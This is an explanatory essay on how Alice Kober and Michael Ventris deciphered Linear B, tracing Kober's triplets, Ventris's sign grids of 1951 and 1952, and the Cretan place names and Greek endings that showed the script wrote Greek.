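In 1952 Ventris recognised that the triplets were Cretan place names and the adjectives formed from them, not cases of a noun. *Athens* and *Athenian* are related in the same way in English. The word in the example above is Phaistos, a town in southern Crete. Its three forms are the name and the Greek adjectives *Phaistios* and *Phaistia*, "of Phaistos", for masculine and feminine nouns. The other triplet is Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, with *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*.

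Kober was right that the two adjectives are inflected forms of one word. The signs that distinguish them, 36 and 57, mark its gender. But the longer forms are related to the short one by derivation, the making of a new word from an existing one, as in *Athenian* from *Athens*. This also explains the contexts, since a list of men and a list of women would need different forms of the adjective, and neither would normally need the name of the town.

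According to Wheeler, Ventris had disagreed with Kober in a six-page letter in May 1948, arguing that the changing endings were "alternative name-formations" rather than inflection. For the triplets, this was closer to the truth than her view that the endings marked grammatical case. But his reason was poor, since he still favoured a link with Etruscan, which he believed showed no sign of inflection. By August 1951 he had changed his mind and was listing words that seemed to be inflected.

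Kober's mistake of treating the three forms as a declension did not harm the table, because the argument about consonants required only a stem ending in a consonant, followed by different vowels. The Greek words *Phaistos* and *Phaistios* share the stem *Phaist-*, so the signs after *pa-i* both had to begin with t, whatever the difference in meaning. (The scribes left out the s before the t.) The argument about vowels required all the words to change in the same way. Kober's third assumption was right about this pattern, because the place names all ended in *-os* and their adjectives in *-ios* or *-ia*.

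Kober's argument could still have failed if the words had been related by derivation, which sometimes changes the consonant at the end of a stem. In English, for example, the t in *democrat* becomes an s sound in *democracy*. A decipherer who met these two words in a syllabary would wrongly conclude that the sign beginning with t and the sign beginning with s share a consonant. Links that recur in many different words are safer than a link from one pair, but Kober had many words for only two of her six types.

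### The cards, the notebooks and the larger grid

Kober's published papers do not describe how she found the triplets, but her files have since shown how. The University of Texas at Austin holds these files, which date from 1932 to 1950. Ancient World Online's *Alice E. Kober Papers Online* (2012) puts the collection at about 188,825 items, while UT Austin (2024) gives more than 200,000 for the notecards alone. She kept the cards in cigarette cartons. Greek Reporter says that she punched holes in them by hand and that each hole corresponded to a way of sorting the data, so she could gather all the cards that shared a property.

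Kober recorded the raw evidence on cards and her analysis in notebooks. In April 2023 Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne and Anthony Bronzo, a graduate student at Austin, worked out how the two were related, according to UT Austin (2023). They found that she came upon the triplets while transferring the data from the cards to the notebooks. This fits her 1948 account of comparing lists in which different endings predominated, because related words would have been scattered over many cards until she grouped them. Davis and Bronzo (2023), in *Deciphering Kober's Contribution to the Decipherment of Linear B*, say that in the seventy years since her death nobody had been able to describe exactly how she made the discovery.

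One notebook, with no precise date, contains a larger version of the grid with twenty signs, ten of them from the published table. Palaima says Kober placed about twenty signs correctly. Wheeler, who compared each sign with its accepted reading, agrees about the published ten but finds the others much less accurate. Kober seems to have been less sure of some of them, since in Wheeler's redrawing the published signs and four of the new ones are in ink, and the remaining six are in pencil.

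Most of Kober's mistakes have an identifiable cause. She put signs 75 and 59, now read *we* and *ta*, in one vowel column, and signs 54 and 04, now read *wa* and *te*, in another. Swapping *ta* and *te* would give one column the vowel e and the other the vowel a. Wheeler suggests that she confused them because they can be endings of the same Greek noun, *-te* for two things and *-ta* for three or more. Without knowing the language, she could hardly have told which was which.

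Other placements probably came from words with two spellings. The name of one goddess appears as both *di-u-ja* and *di-wi-ja*, with sign 10, *u*, in one spelling and sign 40, *wi*, in the other. Kober put the two signs in the same row. Strictly, *u* is a vowel and has no consonant to share, but the link was real because the sound w is very close to u. She also put signs 55 and 48, *nu* and *nwa*, together. Scribes could write the same name as *e-nu-wa-ri-jo* or *e-nwa-ri-jo*, with 48 replacing both *nu* and *wa*. Sign 48 breaks her first assumption, because it stands for two consonants and a vowel. She had put the pair in pencil in the column for the second vowel, which is o, but neither sign contains an o.

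Even in this private notebook she did not guess at any sounds. Ventris, in the 1954 lecture, credited her with the first systematic analysis of the Linear B documents that deliberately stopped short of substituting sounds. He also traced the grid back to her 1948 table. Wheeler found that Ventris adopted its layout and her use of endings and alternative spellings, but worked out the signs' positions himself. Kober died of cancer on 16 May 1950, at forty-three. Bennett's edition of the Pylos tablets, which gave Ventris enough words to build a much larger grid, came out the following year.

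## Ventris's grid

On 28 September 1951 Michael Ventris drew a grid of 51 Linear B signs, about five times as many as Alice Kober had published in 1948. As in her table, signs in the same row were supposed to share a consonant and signs in the same column a vowel. Ventris still did not know how any of them sounded. By today's readings, he had put most of the signs in rows with others that have the same consonant.

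He had almost stopped working on the script the year before. At the beginning of 1950 he sent a questionnaire about the Minoan languages to other scholars, a dozen according to Chadwick and twenty according to the Cambridge Faculty of Classics. Kober told him it was a waste of time. Ten scholars answered, and Ventris translated their answers, added his own views and circulated them as the "Mid-Century Report", fifty years after Evans found the first tablets. The scholars agreed on little and concentrated on finding the signs' sounds. Ventris argued that the first step was to establish which signs replaced one another, whatever they sounded like. He ended the report by calling it his "last small contribution to the problem", because he now had a full-time job as an architect at the Ministry of Education.

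He soon went back to it. Over the next two years he wrote twenty Work Notes, totaling 176 foolscap pages, and posted copies to a small group of scholars at his own expense. Because he sent them out as he wrote them, they preserve his mistakes as well as his results.

Ventris could make little progress until 1951, when Bennett's edition of the Pylos tablets gave him hundreds of new texts and a reliable list of signs. He then counted how often each sign came at the beginning of a word, at the end and in between. Bennett and the Greek scholar K. D. Ktistopoulos made similar tables at about the same time.

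### Signs that begin words

Signs 08, 61 and 38 were especially common at the beginning of words. Signs 08 and 38 were rare elsewhere, but 61 was also fairly common at the end.

In a syllabary that has signs only for plain vowels and for a consonant plus a vowel, every word that begins with a vowel must begin with a plain vowel sign. Inside a word, a plain vowel sign is necessary only when one vowel directly follows another, as in *ruin*. We would write the English word *banana* as ba-na-na, without the sign for plain *a*, because each *a* follows a consonant, but we would write *aroma* as a-ro-ma, because nothing comes before its first vowel. The same rules hold for any language written in such a script.

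Ventris could check his inference about vowel signs against the Cypriot syllabary, which scholars could already read. The Cypriot signs for *a* and *e* are common at the beginning of words and rare inside them. The other vowels show this pattern less clearly, because Greek often uses them in diphthongs or after other vowels. The three Linear B signs are now read as *a* (08), *o* (61) and *e* (38), and here too the *o* fits the pattern least well. One reason is a common ending that puts *o* directly after *a*. For example, the man's name 08-39-32-59 also appears as 08-39-32-59-61, which we now read as *a-pi-qo-ta-o*.

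The vowel explanation was also simpler than Evans's theory that signs 61 and 08 were silent labels for royal and religious words. Evans's theory explained why the two signs so often came first, but both also occur inside words, where such a label would have no function. His followers would have had to give each sign two uses, one silent and one with a sound, while a plain vowel needs only one. Chadwick says that this made the theory less likely without strictly disproving it. In 1952, *The Minoan Linear Signary* also recorded that sign 08 was frequent "especially as initial", in an entry mostly about its shape.

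### The word for "and"

Sign 78 was common at the end of words. One list of weighed goods from Pylos has a heading of twelve words, and seven of them end in 78. The second word is 70-27-04-27, and the fourth has the same four signs with 11-02 before them and 78 after them. So scribes could add 78 to a complete word or leave it off.

Ventris concluded that sign 78 meant "and". The Latin *-que* works this way, attaching to the end of the second of two things, as in *senatus populusque*, "the senate and the people". In the Pylos heading, the second word has no 78 and the third does, which gives "A and B". The next four words all have it, which adds "and C and D and E and F". Ventris identified a few prefixes in a similar way, among them 61-39.

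Ventris had to remove these additions before he could compare word endings. Otherwise a noun with "and" attached would look like another grammatical form of the same noun.

The heading also has sign 38 in the middle of a word, 61-39-77-72-38-75-78, which looks like an exception to the rule about plain vowels. We now read 72-38 as *pe-e*, so the vowel sign appears mid-word because it follows another vowel.

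### Corrections and alternative spellings

Scribes sometimes spelled a word in two ways. If two long words differed in only one sign and appeared in similar contexts, Ventris could assume that they were spellings of the same word and that the differing signs sounded alike.

Ventris could even use corrections, because a scribe who wrote over a sign in wet clay often left traces of the first one. One personal name appears as 38-03-31-06-37, but elsewhere, in the same formula, the scribe began the name with 38 and then changed it to 28. Another word appears as both 08-27-03-20-61 and 08-27-11-20-61, which links 03 and 11. Chadwick compares this evidence to typing errors. He often hit *w* or *r* when he wanted *e*, and from enough such mistakes someone could work out that the three keys are next to each other.

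A link of this sort shows that two signs are similar, but it doesn't show how. They may have the same consonant, like *do* and *du*, or the same vowel, like *do* and *to*. Today's readings show that both kinds were present:

| Signs that replaced each other | Today's readings | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and 28 | e, i | Both are plain vowels |
| 03 and 11 | pa, po | Consonant |
| 44 and 70 | ke, ko | Consonant |
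| 14 and 51 | do, du | Consonant |
| 60 and 76 | ra, rja | Consonant and vowel |
| 38 and 46 | e, je | Vowel |
| 14 and 42 | do, wo | Vowel |
| 44 and 74 | ke, ze | Vowel |

(The *j* is pronounced like English *y*.) All eight links were real, although Ventris was confident only of the first two. The last three would have misled anyone who took them as evidence of a shared consonant.

### The list of 159 words

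Most of the evidence came from word endings. In August 1951 Ventris listed 159 words from Pylos whose endings seemed to change with their grammatical role.

He could tell the forms apart by where they occurred. In one class of tablet, each line repeated the same formula and only one word changed. He took the changing words to be names in their basic form, or nominative. When the same names turned up in other formulas, they had other endings. One form, which he provisionally called the genitive, seemed to mean "of" the person. Another always followed the word 03-02. He found several types of noun, including these:

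| Nominative | "Genitive" | After 03-02 |
|---|---|---|
| 08-39-32-59 | 08-39-32-59-61 | |
| 54-06-59-36 | 54-06-59-36-36 | 54-06-59-36 |
| 11-02-10-04-10 | 11-02-10-04-42 | 11-02-10-04-75 |

The first two types only add a sign, so they do not link signs to each other. In the third type the last sign changes, so signs 10, 42 and 75 should share a consonant, by the argument Kober used for her triplets.

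Ventris pointed out that not all of the links he found in this way could be right, but that a link that recurred in several different words was likely to be. Chadwick gives the probable ones, which came from the Pylos list and from other lists of Knossos words:

| Signs linked by their endings | Today's readings |
|---|---|
| 02, 60 | ro, ra |
| 05, 37 | to, ti |
| 06, 30, 52 | na, ni, no |
| 10, 40, 42, 54, 75 | u, wi, wo, wa, we |
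| 12, 31, 41 | so, sa, si |
| 32, 78 | qo, qe |
| 36, 46 | jo, je |
| 38, 28 | e, i |
| 44, 70 | ke, ko |
| 53, 76 | ri, rja |

Of these 25 signs, only sign 10 is out of place. It is the plain vowel *u*, grouped with signs that begin with the similar sound *w*. Kober had made the same connection in her notebook. The example in the previous table shows how the error arose. We now read its three forms as *po-ro-u-te-u*, *po-ro-u-te-wo* and *po-ro-u-te-we*. The stem of the name ends in a sound that scribes wrote as *u* at the end of a word and as *w* before another vowel.

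Alternative spellings also supported two of the groups, linking sign 38 to 28 and sign 44 to 70. Ventris was beginning to have separate kinds of evidence for the same link, which Kober's table had lacked.

### Masculine and feminine pairs

The word list said a lot about consonants and little about vowels. For the vowels, Ventris used words that changed with gender, which he could identify from the ideograms for men and women. In September 1951 he had four pairs of endings:

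| Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|
| 02 | 60 |
| 12 | 31 |
| 36 | 57 |
| 42 | 54 |

The two words for "total", 05-12 and 05-31, give the second pair, and the words for "boy" and "girl", 70-42 and 70-54, give the fourth.

Kober's argument about vowels applies here too. If Linear B nouns all formed their feminines in the same way, as Latin *bonus* and *servus* become *bona* and *serva*, the four masculine signs shared one vowel and the four feminine signs shared another. The signs in each row of the table would then share a consonant, and the signs in each column would share a vowel.

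The four pairs are now read as *ro* and *ra*, *so* and *sa*, *jo* and *ja*, and *wo* and *wa*, so the table was correct. Ventris doubted the third pair because he had other reasons to think that the words ending in 57 were plurals. Kober's table of triplets had depended on the same two signs, 36 and 57.

He extended the idea to the other endings, giving the nominatives, the genitives and the various derived words their own columns, on the theory that endings with the same function usually contain the same vowel. This assumption is weaker than the one about consonants, because a language can easily have several nominative endings with different vowels, as Latin has *-us* and *-a*.

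### The grid of 28 September

Ventris now had to fit all of this into one table. Sign 12, for example, shared a row with 31, its feminine partner, and with 41, which replaced it in inflected words. As a masculine ending, it also belonged in a column with 02, which shared a different row with 60. Each sign he added this way could connect others.

Ventris did not know how large to make the table, because nobody knew how many consonants or vowels the language had. *How American linguist helped unlock secrets Linear B* (2013), a report by the American public radio network PRI, quotes him comparing the work to a crossword whose black squares "haven't been printed for you". By combining the different kinds of link, he reduced the columns to five and the consonant rows to fifteen. He also set aside a row for plain vowels and another for a possible semi-vowel, a sound like English *y* or *w*.

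This is the September grid, with the signs of each row in Ventris's order. Question marks follow the signs he thought doubtful. The last column lists the signs that, in today's readings, don't share a consonant with the rest of their row.

| Row | Signs | Today's readings | Out of place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vowels | 61, 08 | o, a | |
| Semi-vowel | 59, 57 | ta, ja | 59 |
| 1 | 40, 10, 75, 42, 54 | wi, u, we, wo, wa | 10 |
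| 2 | 39, 11, 03 | pi, po, pa | |
| 3 | 14?, 51, 01 | do, du, da | |
| 4 | 37, 05, 66 | ti, to, tja | |
| 5 | 41, 12, 55, 31 | si, so, nu, sa | 55 |
| 6 | 30, 52, 24, 06 | ni, no, ne, na | |
| 7 | 46, 36 | je, jo | |
| 8 | 73, 15, 72?, 80 | mi, mo, pe, ma | 72 |
| 9 | 70, 44, 74? | ko, ke, ze | 74 |
| 10 | 53, 04?, 76, 20 | ri, te, rja, zo | 04, 20 |
| 11 | 60, 02, 27, 26, 33 | ra, ro, re, ru, rai | |
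| 12 | 28, 38, 77 | i, e, ka | 77 |
| 13 | 32, 78 | qo, qe | |
| 14 | 07 | di | |
| 15 | 67 | ki | |

Two signs have a row to themselves. Of the other 49, 41 fit their row and eight do not. Three of the four signs Ventris marked as doubtful are among the eight, so he had a good sense of which placements were weak. The links that recurred in the word endings were also much more reliable than the rest. Only one of the 25 signs in those ten groups is out of place, compared with seven of the other 24.

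The grid puts 63 pairs of signs in the same row, and 43 of these pairs share a consonant (or are both plain vowels). If Ventris had placed the same signs in the same rows at random, about four would. In all, 86 pairs of signs on the grid share a consonant, so he had found half of them. Most of the pairs he missed have consonants that he had divided between two or more rows. The *r* signs are in rows 10 and 11, the *d* signs in rows 3 and 14, and the *k* signs in rows 9, 12 and 15.

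Row 12 is the worst, because all three of its signs are in the wrong row. Ventris was right to connect 28 and 38, but they are the plain vowels *i* and *e* and should have been in the same row as 61 and 08. The count of word beginnings had already suggested that 38 was a plain vowel. Sign 77 is *ka* and belongs with 70 and 44.

Rows 1 and 11 have a sign in every column, so they also test the vowels:

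| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 40 (wi) | 10 (u) | 75 (we) | 42 (wo) | 54 (wa) |
| Row 11 | 60 (ra) | 02 (ro) | 27 (re) | 26 (ru) | 33 (rai) |

The two rows agree only in the third and fifth columns, if we count *rai* as an *a*. But swapping 10 and 42 would correct the second and fourth columns. Only 60 would then be wrong, and it should be in column 5.

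The gender table had put 42 with 02 and 54 with 60. The September grid separated both pairs, probably because Ventris also sorted columns by grammatical function. The chart's heading for column 2 describes its signs as typical nominative endings. Sign 10 is a nominative ending, like 02, and it seems to have taken the place where 42 belonged.

Other mistakes also have ordinary explanations. Sign 74 is in the *k* row next to 44 because the two signs replaced each other in spelling, but they share a vowel, not a consonant. Row 11 had no room for 53 and 76 because it already had five signs, one for each vowel. Linear B has extra signs for *rja* and *rai* that a simple syllabary would not need.

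### November 1951 to March 1952

In November Ventris found a better way to identify one of the vowels. All the nouns that ended in sign 10 in the nominative ended in 42 in the genitive and in 75 after the word 03-02. He noticed that only certain signs could come just before these endings. The simplest explanation was that the ending always began with the same vowel, so every sign before it had to contain that vowel.

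English has a few endings of this type. In a syllabic script, *engineer*, *volunteer* and *mountaineer* would all have a sign with the same long *e* before the final *r*, though its consonant could vary. Someone who collected the signs that came before the *r* in such words would have a list of signs that shared a vowel, without knowing which vowel it was.

Ventris used this to rebuild the third column, which now had eleven signs: 75, 55, 24, 72, 44, 04, 27, 38, 78, 13 and 09. He could not yet assign 13 and 09 to rows. Today we read all eleven, in the same order, as *we, nu, ne, pe, ke, te, re, e, qe, me* and *se*, so only 55 was in the wrong column. The method worked better than sorting by function because it depended on a restriction that the sounds imposed on nouns with this ending, which can differ in almost everything else.

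The ending is Greek *-eus*, as in the name Odysseus. In the same note, Ventris wrote that *-eus* was "an almost perfect equivalent" of the function he had found for 10. He also mentioned the "remoter possibility" that the tablets were in Greek, though the word forms he had seen made him think this unlikely. They did not fit Greek if Linear B followed Cypriot spelling rules. He kept comparing the endings with Etruscan ones, without much success.

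By February 1952 Ventris had revised the grid. This version, which he sent out in Work Note 17, was the last he circulated before the decipherment. Most of the rows were the same as in September, but he had added a few signs and put several alternative positions in brackets. Three of these alternatives corrected earlier mistakes. He allowed that 04 (*te*) might belong in the row of 37 and 05, and that 57 might go with 36 and 46, which also begin with *j*. He also gave 20 (*zo*) a second possible position next to 74 (*ze*). Row 12 was unchanged, except that he marked 77 as doubtful.

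The columns had also become more consistent. The first included 30, 37, 41, 53 and 73, which all have the vowel *i*, and the second included 02, 05, 12, 14, 15, 52 and 70, which all have *o*. But 60 was still wrongly placed in the first column and 10 in the second.

The February grid also had tentative sounds, which were much less reliable than the positions. Ventris suggested *i*, *o*, *e* and *a* for four of the columns, and all four were correct. Of the fifteen consonants, Chadwick counts six as correct or nearly so:

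- *p* for the row of 39, 03 and 11, which Ventris gave only as an alternative
- *t* for the row of 37 and 05, and also for the row of 14 and 01, which is really *d*
- *n* for the row of 30, 52, 24 and 06
- *r* or *l* for the row of 53 and 76, and *l* for the row of 60, 02 and 27

Ventris had taken most of these sound values from Etruscan parallels. Judson also finds that many of the sounds in this version are wrong but that the relationships between signs are mostly accurate.

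Ventris guessed at sounds while he was still building the grid, although he is sometimes described as having waited, as Kober did. Wheeler points out that almost all of his charts, though not the one in Work Note 15, included sound values, and cites Margalit Fox's estimate that 70% of the values in Work Note 1 were wrong. Palaima goes further, saying that Ventris was forcing Etruscan values on the material until the final months, and thinks that Chadwick's account created a "myth of inevitability", in which a logical method was bound to succeed. Both criticisms seem fair. But Ventris placed signs in the grid mainly by how they behaved in words, so a bad guess about a sound did not usually move a sign to the wrong row.

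In the Work Notes of that winter, Ventris also gave up the idea that a common ideogram stood for flax, which he had proposed because it looked like a ball of thread on a spindle. He decided that it stood for some commodity used to pay wages, and hinted at grain. The ideogram probably means wheat.

Work Note 19, of 20 March 1952, was about the ending 41, which Ventris correctly identified as a plural ending in some words. We now read it as *si*. In Greek, this syllable can end a plural noun to mean "to" or "for" those things, but it also ends many verbs. The Pylos heading with the seven "ands" has an example of each. The word 38-44-41-78, *e-ke-si-qe*, means "and for spears", while 36-14-12-41, *jo-do-so-si*, contains the verb "they will give". Ventris had put both kinds of word in one group, and he again looked for Etruscan parallels that did not exist.

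### Placing a sign and giving it a sound

An error in the grid usually affected only the misplaced sign. Suppose row 5 contains signs 41, 12, 31 and, by mistake, 55, which is really *nu*. If someone works out that the signs in this row begin with *s*, the first three get the right consonant and 55 gets the wrong one. Every word that contains 55 will have one wrong syllable, but the rest of the word will be readable. The other three signs don't depend on 55, because their links to each other come from different words.

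Combining two rows by mistake would have been much worse, and one false link could have done it. Signs 14 and 42, *do* and *wo*, replace each other in spelling because they share a vowel. If Ventris had thought they shared a consonant, he would have had to join row 3 to row 1, giving eight signs the same consonant. The mistake would probably have been obvious, because a simple syllabary with five vowels should have at most five signs per consonant, though the limit is not exact, since Linear B has those extra signs for *r*. Ventris made the safer mistake of dividing consonants between rows. If two rows should be one, a decipherer can find the consonant of each separately and then notice that it is the same.

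A wrong sound value would cause far more errors than a wrong position, because it would carry over to the rest of the row and column. A wrong value for 30 would also lead to wrong values for 52, 24 and 06 in its row and 37, 41, 53 and 73 in its column, and it would be hard to find a tablet that used none of these signs. Wrong values should therefore quickly produce nonsense across many texts, and correct ones should make many words readable at once.

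Kober's table had reduced ten signs to seven unknown sounds, and Ventris's grid reduced 51 signs to about twenty. In principle, fifteen correct values, one from each consonant row and together covering all five columns, would be enough to work out every sign in those rows. In practice, a decipherer could start with far fewer, because each new word that made sense would supply more values.

Ventris had seen this by 3 September 1951, before he drew the five-column version. In Work Note 15 he wrote that once the grid was good enough, it would need only a small number of sound values, and that "some happy accident or intuition" might supply them at any time. He thought it would be better to wait for the full Knossos texts, which came out early in 1952.

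## Knossos place names and the appearance of Greek

On 1 June 1952 Michael Ventris wrote the last of his twenty Work Notes, titled "Are the Knossos and Pylos Tablets written in Greek?" He called it "a frivolous digression", and according to Chadwick he expected to disprove the idea soon. His argument began with words he took for place names. It did not depend on the language of the tablets, because a town often keeps its name when its people change language.

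Ventris tested the names against his February grid. Nash counts 48 signs on it, only seven of them wrong.

### Why the triplets looked like place names

Ventris placed Kober's triplets in a group of words he called "Category 3". These words did not seem to be people's names, yet they appeared as the main entries in lists of very different goods. They often came in the same order, as towns would if the clerks worked through a standard list. At each site, about a dozen of them accounted for far more entries than the others.

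Ventris compared the Category 3 words with accounts from Ugarit, a city on the Syrian coast whose records date from the same period and could already be read. Clerks there listed goods under towns and under "corporations", meaning organised groups of people. Such groups could exist in any kingdom, so Ventris thought that the Category 3 words found at both Knossos and Pylos were probably the names of corporations. Words found at only one site were more likely to be the names of towns and villages around it. Nikoloudis points out in *Commemorating the decipherment of Linear B and the discovery of Mycenaean Greek* that Kober's triplets occur at Knossos but not at Pylos. So they were probably the names of Cretan towns, and the longer forms in each set were adjectives formed from those names.

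Other scholars explained similar facts differently. In the chapter "Linear Script B" of *Scripta Minoa II*, which had come out earlier that year, John Myres observed that most words on the tablets occurred only two or three times, while a few occurred fifteen or twenty times. He took the rare words to be names of private persons and the common ones names of the officials who dealt with them. Hrozný had preferred to read the main words on the tablets about goods as places, but Myres thought there were too many of them to be villages, even in Crete "of the hundred cities".

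Myres was probably half right. In *The Geography of the Mycenaean Kingdoms* (2011), the archaeologist John Bennet (no relation to Emmett Bennett, who edited the Pylos tablets) describes a Knossos tablet that records 80 rams and 20 ewes beside two words. One word is now thought to be a shepherd's name, and the other is the name of the town Tulissos. Almost thirty other words appear in the same position as the town's name on similar tablets.

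The difference between Knossos and Pylos did not show which of the two theories was right, because two palaces would have different officials as well as different towns. The adjectives were better evidence, because languages commonly have words for the men and women of a town but seldom need such words for every official.

### Three starting values

Ventris then needed more reliable sound values than those he had guessed from Etruscan. He inferred one from how scribes used a sign and took two from the Cypriot syllabary.

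Sign 08 was so common at the beginning of words that it was probably a plain vowel, and Ventris took it to be *a*. Judson adds that it resembles the Cypriot sign for *a*.

Sign 06 looks like Cypriot *na*. If it was *na*, every sign in its row began with n.

Sign 37 looks almost the same as Cypriot *ti*, which suggested to Ventris that every sign in its column contained *i*. Signs in the column also often came before sign 57, which he thought might be *ja*, but never before sign 61, which he thought was the plain vowel *i*. This supported the same conclusion, because an *i* sound leads easily into *ja*, while a second *i* directly after the first would be odd.

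He was right about the column but wrong about 61, which is *o*. The pattern he had noticed arose because Linear B scribes normally wrote the slight *y* sound that speakers make between an i and a following vowel. They therefore spelled *-io* with 36, *jo*, and rarely needed a plain *o* after an i.

The table below shows the part of the February grid that mattered most in Work Note 20. It omits the signs that Ventris put in brackets and some others.

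| Row | Column I | Column II | Column III | Column IV | Column V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 40 | 10 | 75 | 42 | 54 |
| V | | 14 | | | 01 |
| VI | 37 | 05 | | | |
| VII | 41 | 12 | 55 | | 31 |
| VIII | 30 | 52 | 24 | | 06 |
| IX | 73 | 15 | | | 80 |
| X | | 70 | 44 | | |
| XI | 53 | | | | |
| XII | 60 | 02 | 27 | 26 | 33 |

The two Cypriot values give sounds to two rows (n for VIII and t for VI) and two columns (i for I and a for V). Sign 30 is in the n row and the i column, so it must be *ni*. Ventris now had both the consonant and the vowel of three signs in this table, 37, 06 and 30. For another thirteen he had either the consonant or the vowel. For example, he knew that 52 began with n and that 73 contained i.

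### Amnisos, Knossos and Tulissos

The first name Ventris looked for was Amnisos. Later Greeks knew the name, since Odysseus claims in the *Odyssey* that the wind carried him there. In the 1930s the Greek archaeologist Spyridon Marinatos had excavated Minoan remains at the site, which he identified as the port of Knossos. People had therefore used the place in the Bronze Age, and the palace clerks had good reason to mention it.

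A simple syllabary cannot write *mn* without putting a vowel after the m. In Cypriot spelling this extra vowel copies the next real one, so Amnisos would be written *a-mi-ni-so* if the scribes of Knossos left out the final s. Ventris already had values for the first sign, 08, and the third, 30. He searched for words that fitted and found, as quoted by Bennet, that "one common sign-group, and one only, contains these signs". The word was 08-73-30-12, the shortest form in one of Kober's triplets.

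Signs 73 and 30 are in the same column of the grid, as *mi* and *ni* should be. This is only a small check, because a quarter of the signs in the table are in that column and the match would happen fairly often by chance.

The identification also helped determine the sounds of other signs in the table. If 73 was *mi*, row IX began with m. If 12 was *so*, row VII began with s and column II contained o. The number of signs in the table with a known consonant and vowel rose from three to eleven: *ti, to, si, so, sa, ni, no, na, mi, mo* and *ma*. All eleven agree with today's readings.

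Another very common word was 70-52-12. The last two signs were now *no* and *so*, and 70 was in the same column, so the word read *?o-no-so*. If the missing consonant is k, the word is *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. The extra o in the first syllable copies the vowel of the next syllable, as the extra i does in *a-mi-ni-so*.

Chadwick later called the Cretan names "a starting point and a proof of the decipherment". Ventris chose sound values to fit Amnisos, so that name could only be a starting point. Knossos was closer to a test, because most of the values used to read it came from Amnisos and the grid.

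The third name, 69-53-12, was less certain. Ventris suggested *tu-li-so*, for Tulissos, an important town in central Crete. Sign 69 was rare and not on the grid, so he had to supply the whole first syllable. For sign 53 he had the vowel i, but only an earlier guess that the consonant was r or l. Other names ending in *-isos* could have fitted nearly as well.

### Coriander and the Greek endings

Ventris turned next to a word for something recorded at both sites, beside an ideogram that looks like a mug with a lid. At Knossos the spelling was 70-53-57-14-52, and at Pylos 70-53-25-01-06. The grid showed that the last two signs had the same consonants in both spellings and differed only in their vowels. Signs 14 and 01 are in one row, and 52 and 06 in another. Ventris read the Knossos form as roughly *ko-ri-ja-to-no*, and recognised the Greek *koriannon* or *koriandron*, the spice coriander.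 (Signs 14 and 01 are really *do* and *da*, but he took their row to begin with t.)

A Greek word for a spice was weak evidence that the language was Greek, because Greek had probably borrowed the word. Judson notes that the place names were weak evidence for the same reason.

Grammar was stronger evidence, since languages borrow endings much less readily than names and words for goods. The two longer forms of Amnisos now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*. If scribes left out s and n at the end of a word, and i after another vowel, these were the Greek adjectives *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*, or their plurals *Amnisioi* and *Amnisiai*.

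The same assumptions explained a genitive ending that had looked strange. Many men's names ended in sign 36 and formed the genitive by adding a second 36, giving the ending *-jo-jo*. Homer has an old genitive in *-oio*, as in *Priamoio*, "of Priam". A name in *-ios* would have a genitive in *-ioio*, spelled *-jo-jo*.

Other names formed the genitive by adding 61. Greek feminine nouns in *-a* have a genitive in *-as*, which would look the same as the nominative if scribes omitted the s. Ventris found a word that behaved this way, 28-46-27-57, now read as *i-je-re-ja*, "priestess". But he could not explain the added 61 in the other names, because he had given it the wrong value, *i* instead of *o*. With *o*, the name 08-39-32-59-61 ends in *-ta-o*, which matches another Homeric genitive, the *-ao* of *Atreidao*, "of the son of Atreus".

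### How "boy" corrected the grid

The words for "boy", 70-42, and "girl", 70-54, both began with sign 70, which was now *ko*. Greek has several words for "boy", but only one that could start this way. In the dialect of Athens it is *koros*, with the feminine *kore*, and Homer has *kouros*. Linguists had explained these differences by an older form, *korwos*, whose w later disappeared. The dialect of Arcadia preserves the feminine *korwa*. Ventris saw that 70-42 and 70-54 could be *ko-wo* and *ko-wa* if the scribes left out the r before the w.

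This gave row II the consonant w, but for sign 42 to be *wo*, it had to move to column II with the other o signs, and sign 10 was already there. The simplest fix was to swap them.

Ventris could check the swap against the nouns that ended in 10, 42 or 75 depending on their case. These signs always followed one from column III, whose vowel he thought was *e*, so the endings now read *-e-?*, *-e-wo* and *-e-we*. Greek nouns in *-eus* have an old genitive in *-ewos*, so 10 had to be *u*. He had noticed in November that *-eus* matched the ending 10 well, but he had no sound values to support the match then. The form in *-e-we* fitted less well, because he expected *-ewi*. He suggested that it was a locative, a case for place that later Greek had lost.

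Ventris could read the word for "total" without any new values. Signs 05, 12 and 31 had had the values *to*, *so* and *sa* since the reading of Amnisos, so 05-12 and 05-31 read *to-so* and *to-sa*. In Greek, *tosos* means "so much" and its plural "so many". Three years earlier, Kober had shown that the words marked totals on the tablets, without knowing how they were pronounced, and the readings gave a Greek word with almost the same meaning. This is one of the best pieces of evidence in the note, because Ventris had not used the word to choose the values.

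A longer form of the word used for totals, 05-12-45, ends in the same extra sign as 08-73-30-12-45, a fourth form of Amnisos. Ventris tried reading sign 45 as *te*, which could also stand for *de* or *the*, so the ending could be Greek for either "to" or "from". The sign is *de*, and the word means "to Amnisos". Bennet gives *ko-no-so-de*, "to Knossos", as another example.

Finally, two words from the Knossos chariot tablets, 08-60-26-57 and 08-30-57-39, read *a-ra-ru-ja a-ni-ja-phi*, which is good Greek for "fitted with reins". The ending *-phi* is common in Homer. The reading showed that row XII had the consonant r and that sign 60, which had been in the wrong column since September, belonged in the a column. Ventris wrote that "the Greek chimera" was raising its head again.

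The next table counts the 28 signs in the table above after each step, if we simply read new sounds along the rows and columns.

| Step | Consonant and vowel known | One of the two known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *na* and *ti* | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Amnisos | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| Knossos | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Tulissos | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| Coriander | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| "Boy" and "girl" | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Nouns in *-eus* | 23 | 5 | 0 |
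| "Fitted with reins" | 28 | 0 | 0 |

Counting plain *u* as fully known, 24 of the final 28 values agree with today's readings. Of the other four, signs 14 and 01 have t instead of d, sign 33 has *ra* instead of *rai*, and sign 55 has *se* instead of *nu*. Ventris had put sign 55 in the wrong row and the wrong column.

### The objection from "and"

Ventris ended Work Note 20 by predicting that this approach would "come to an impasse, or dissipate itself in absurdities". One of his main objections concerned sign 78, the suffix he had identified as "and". The Greek suffix for "and" is *te*, but 78 could not be *te* on the grid because it was in a different row from the t signs.

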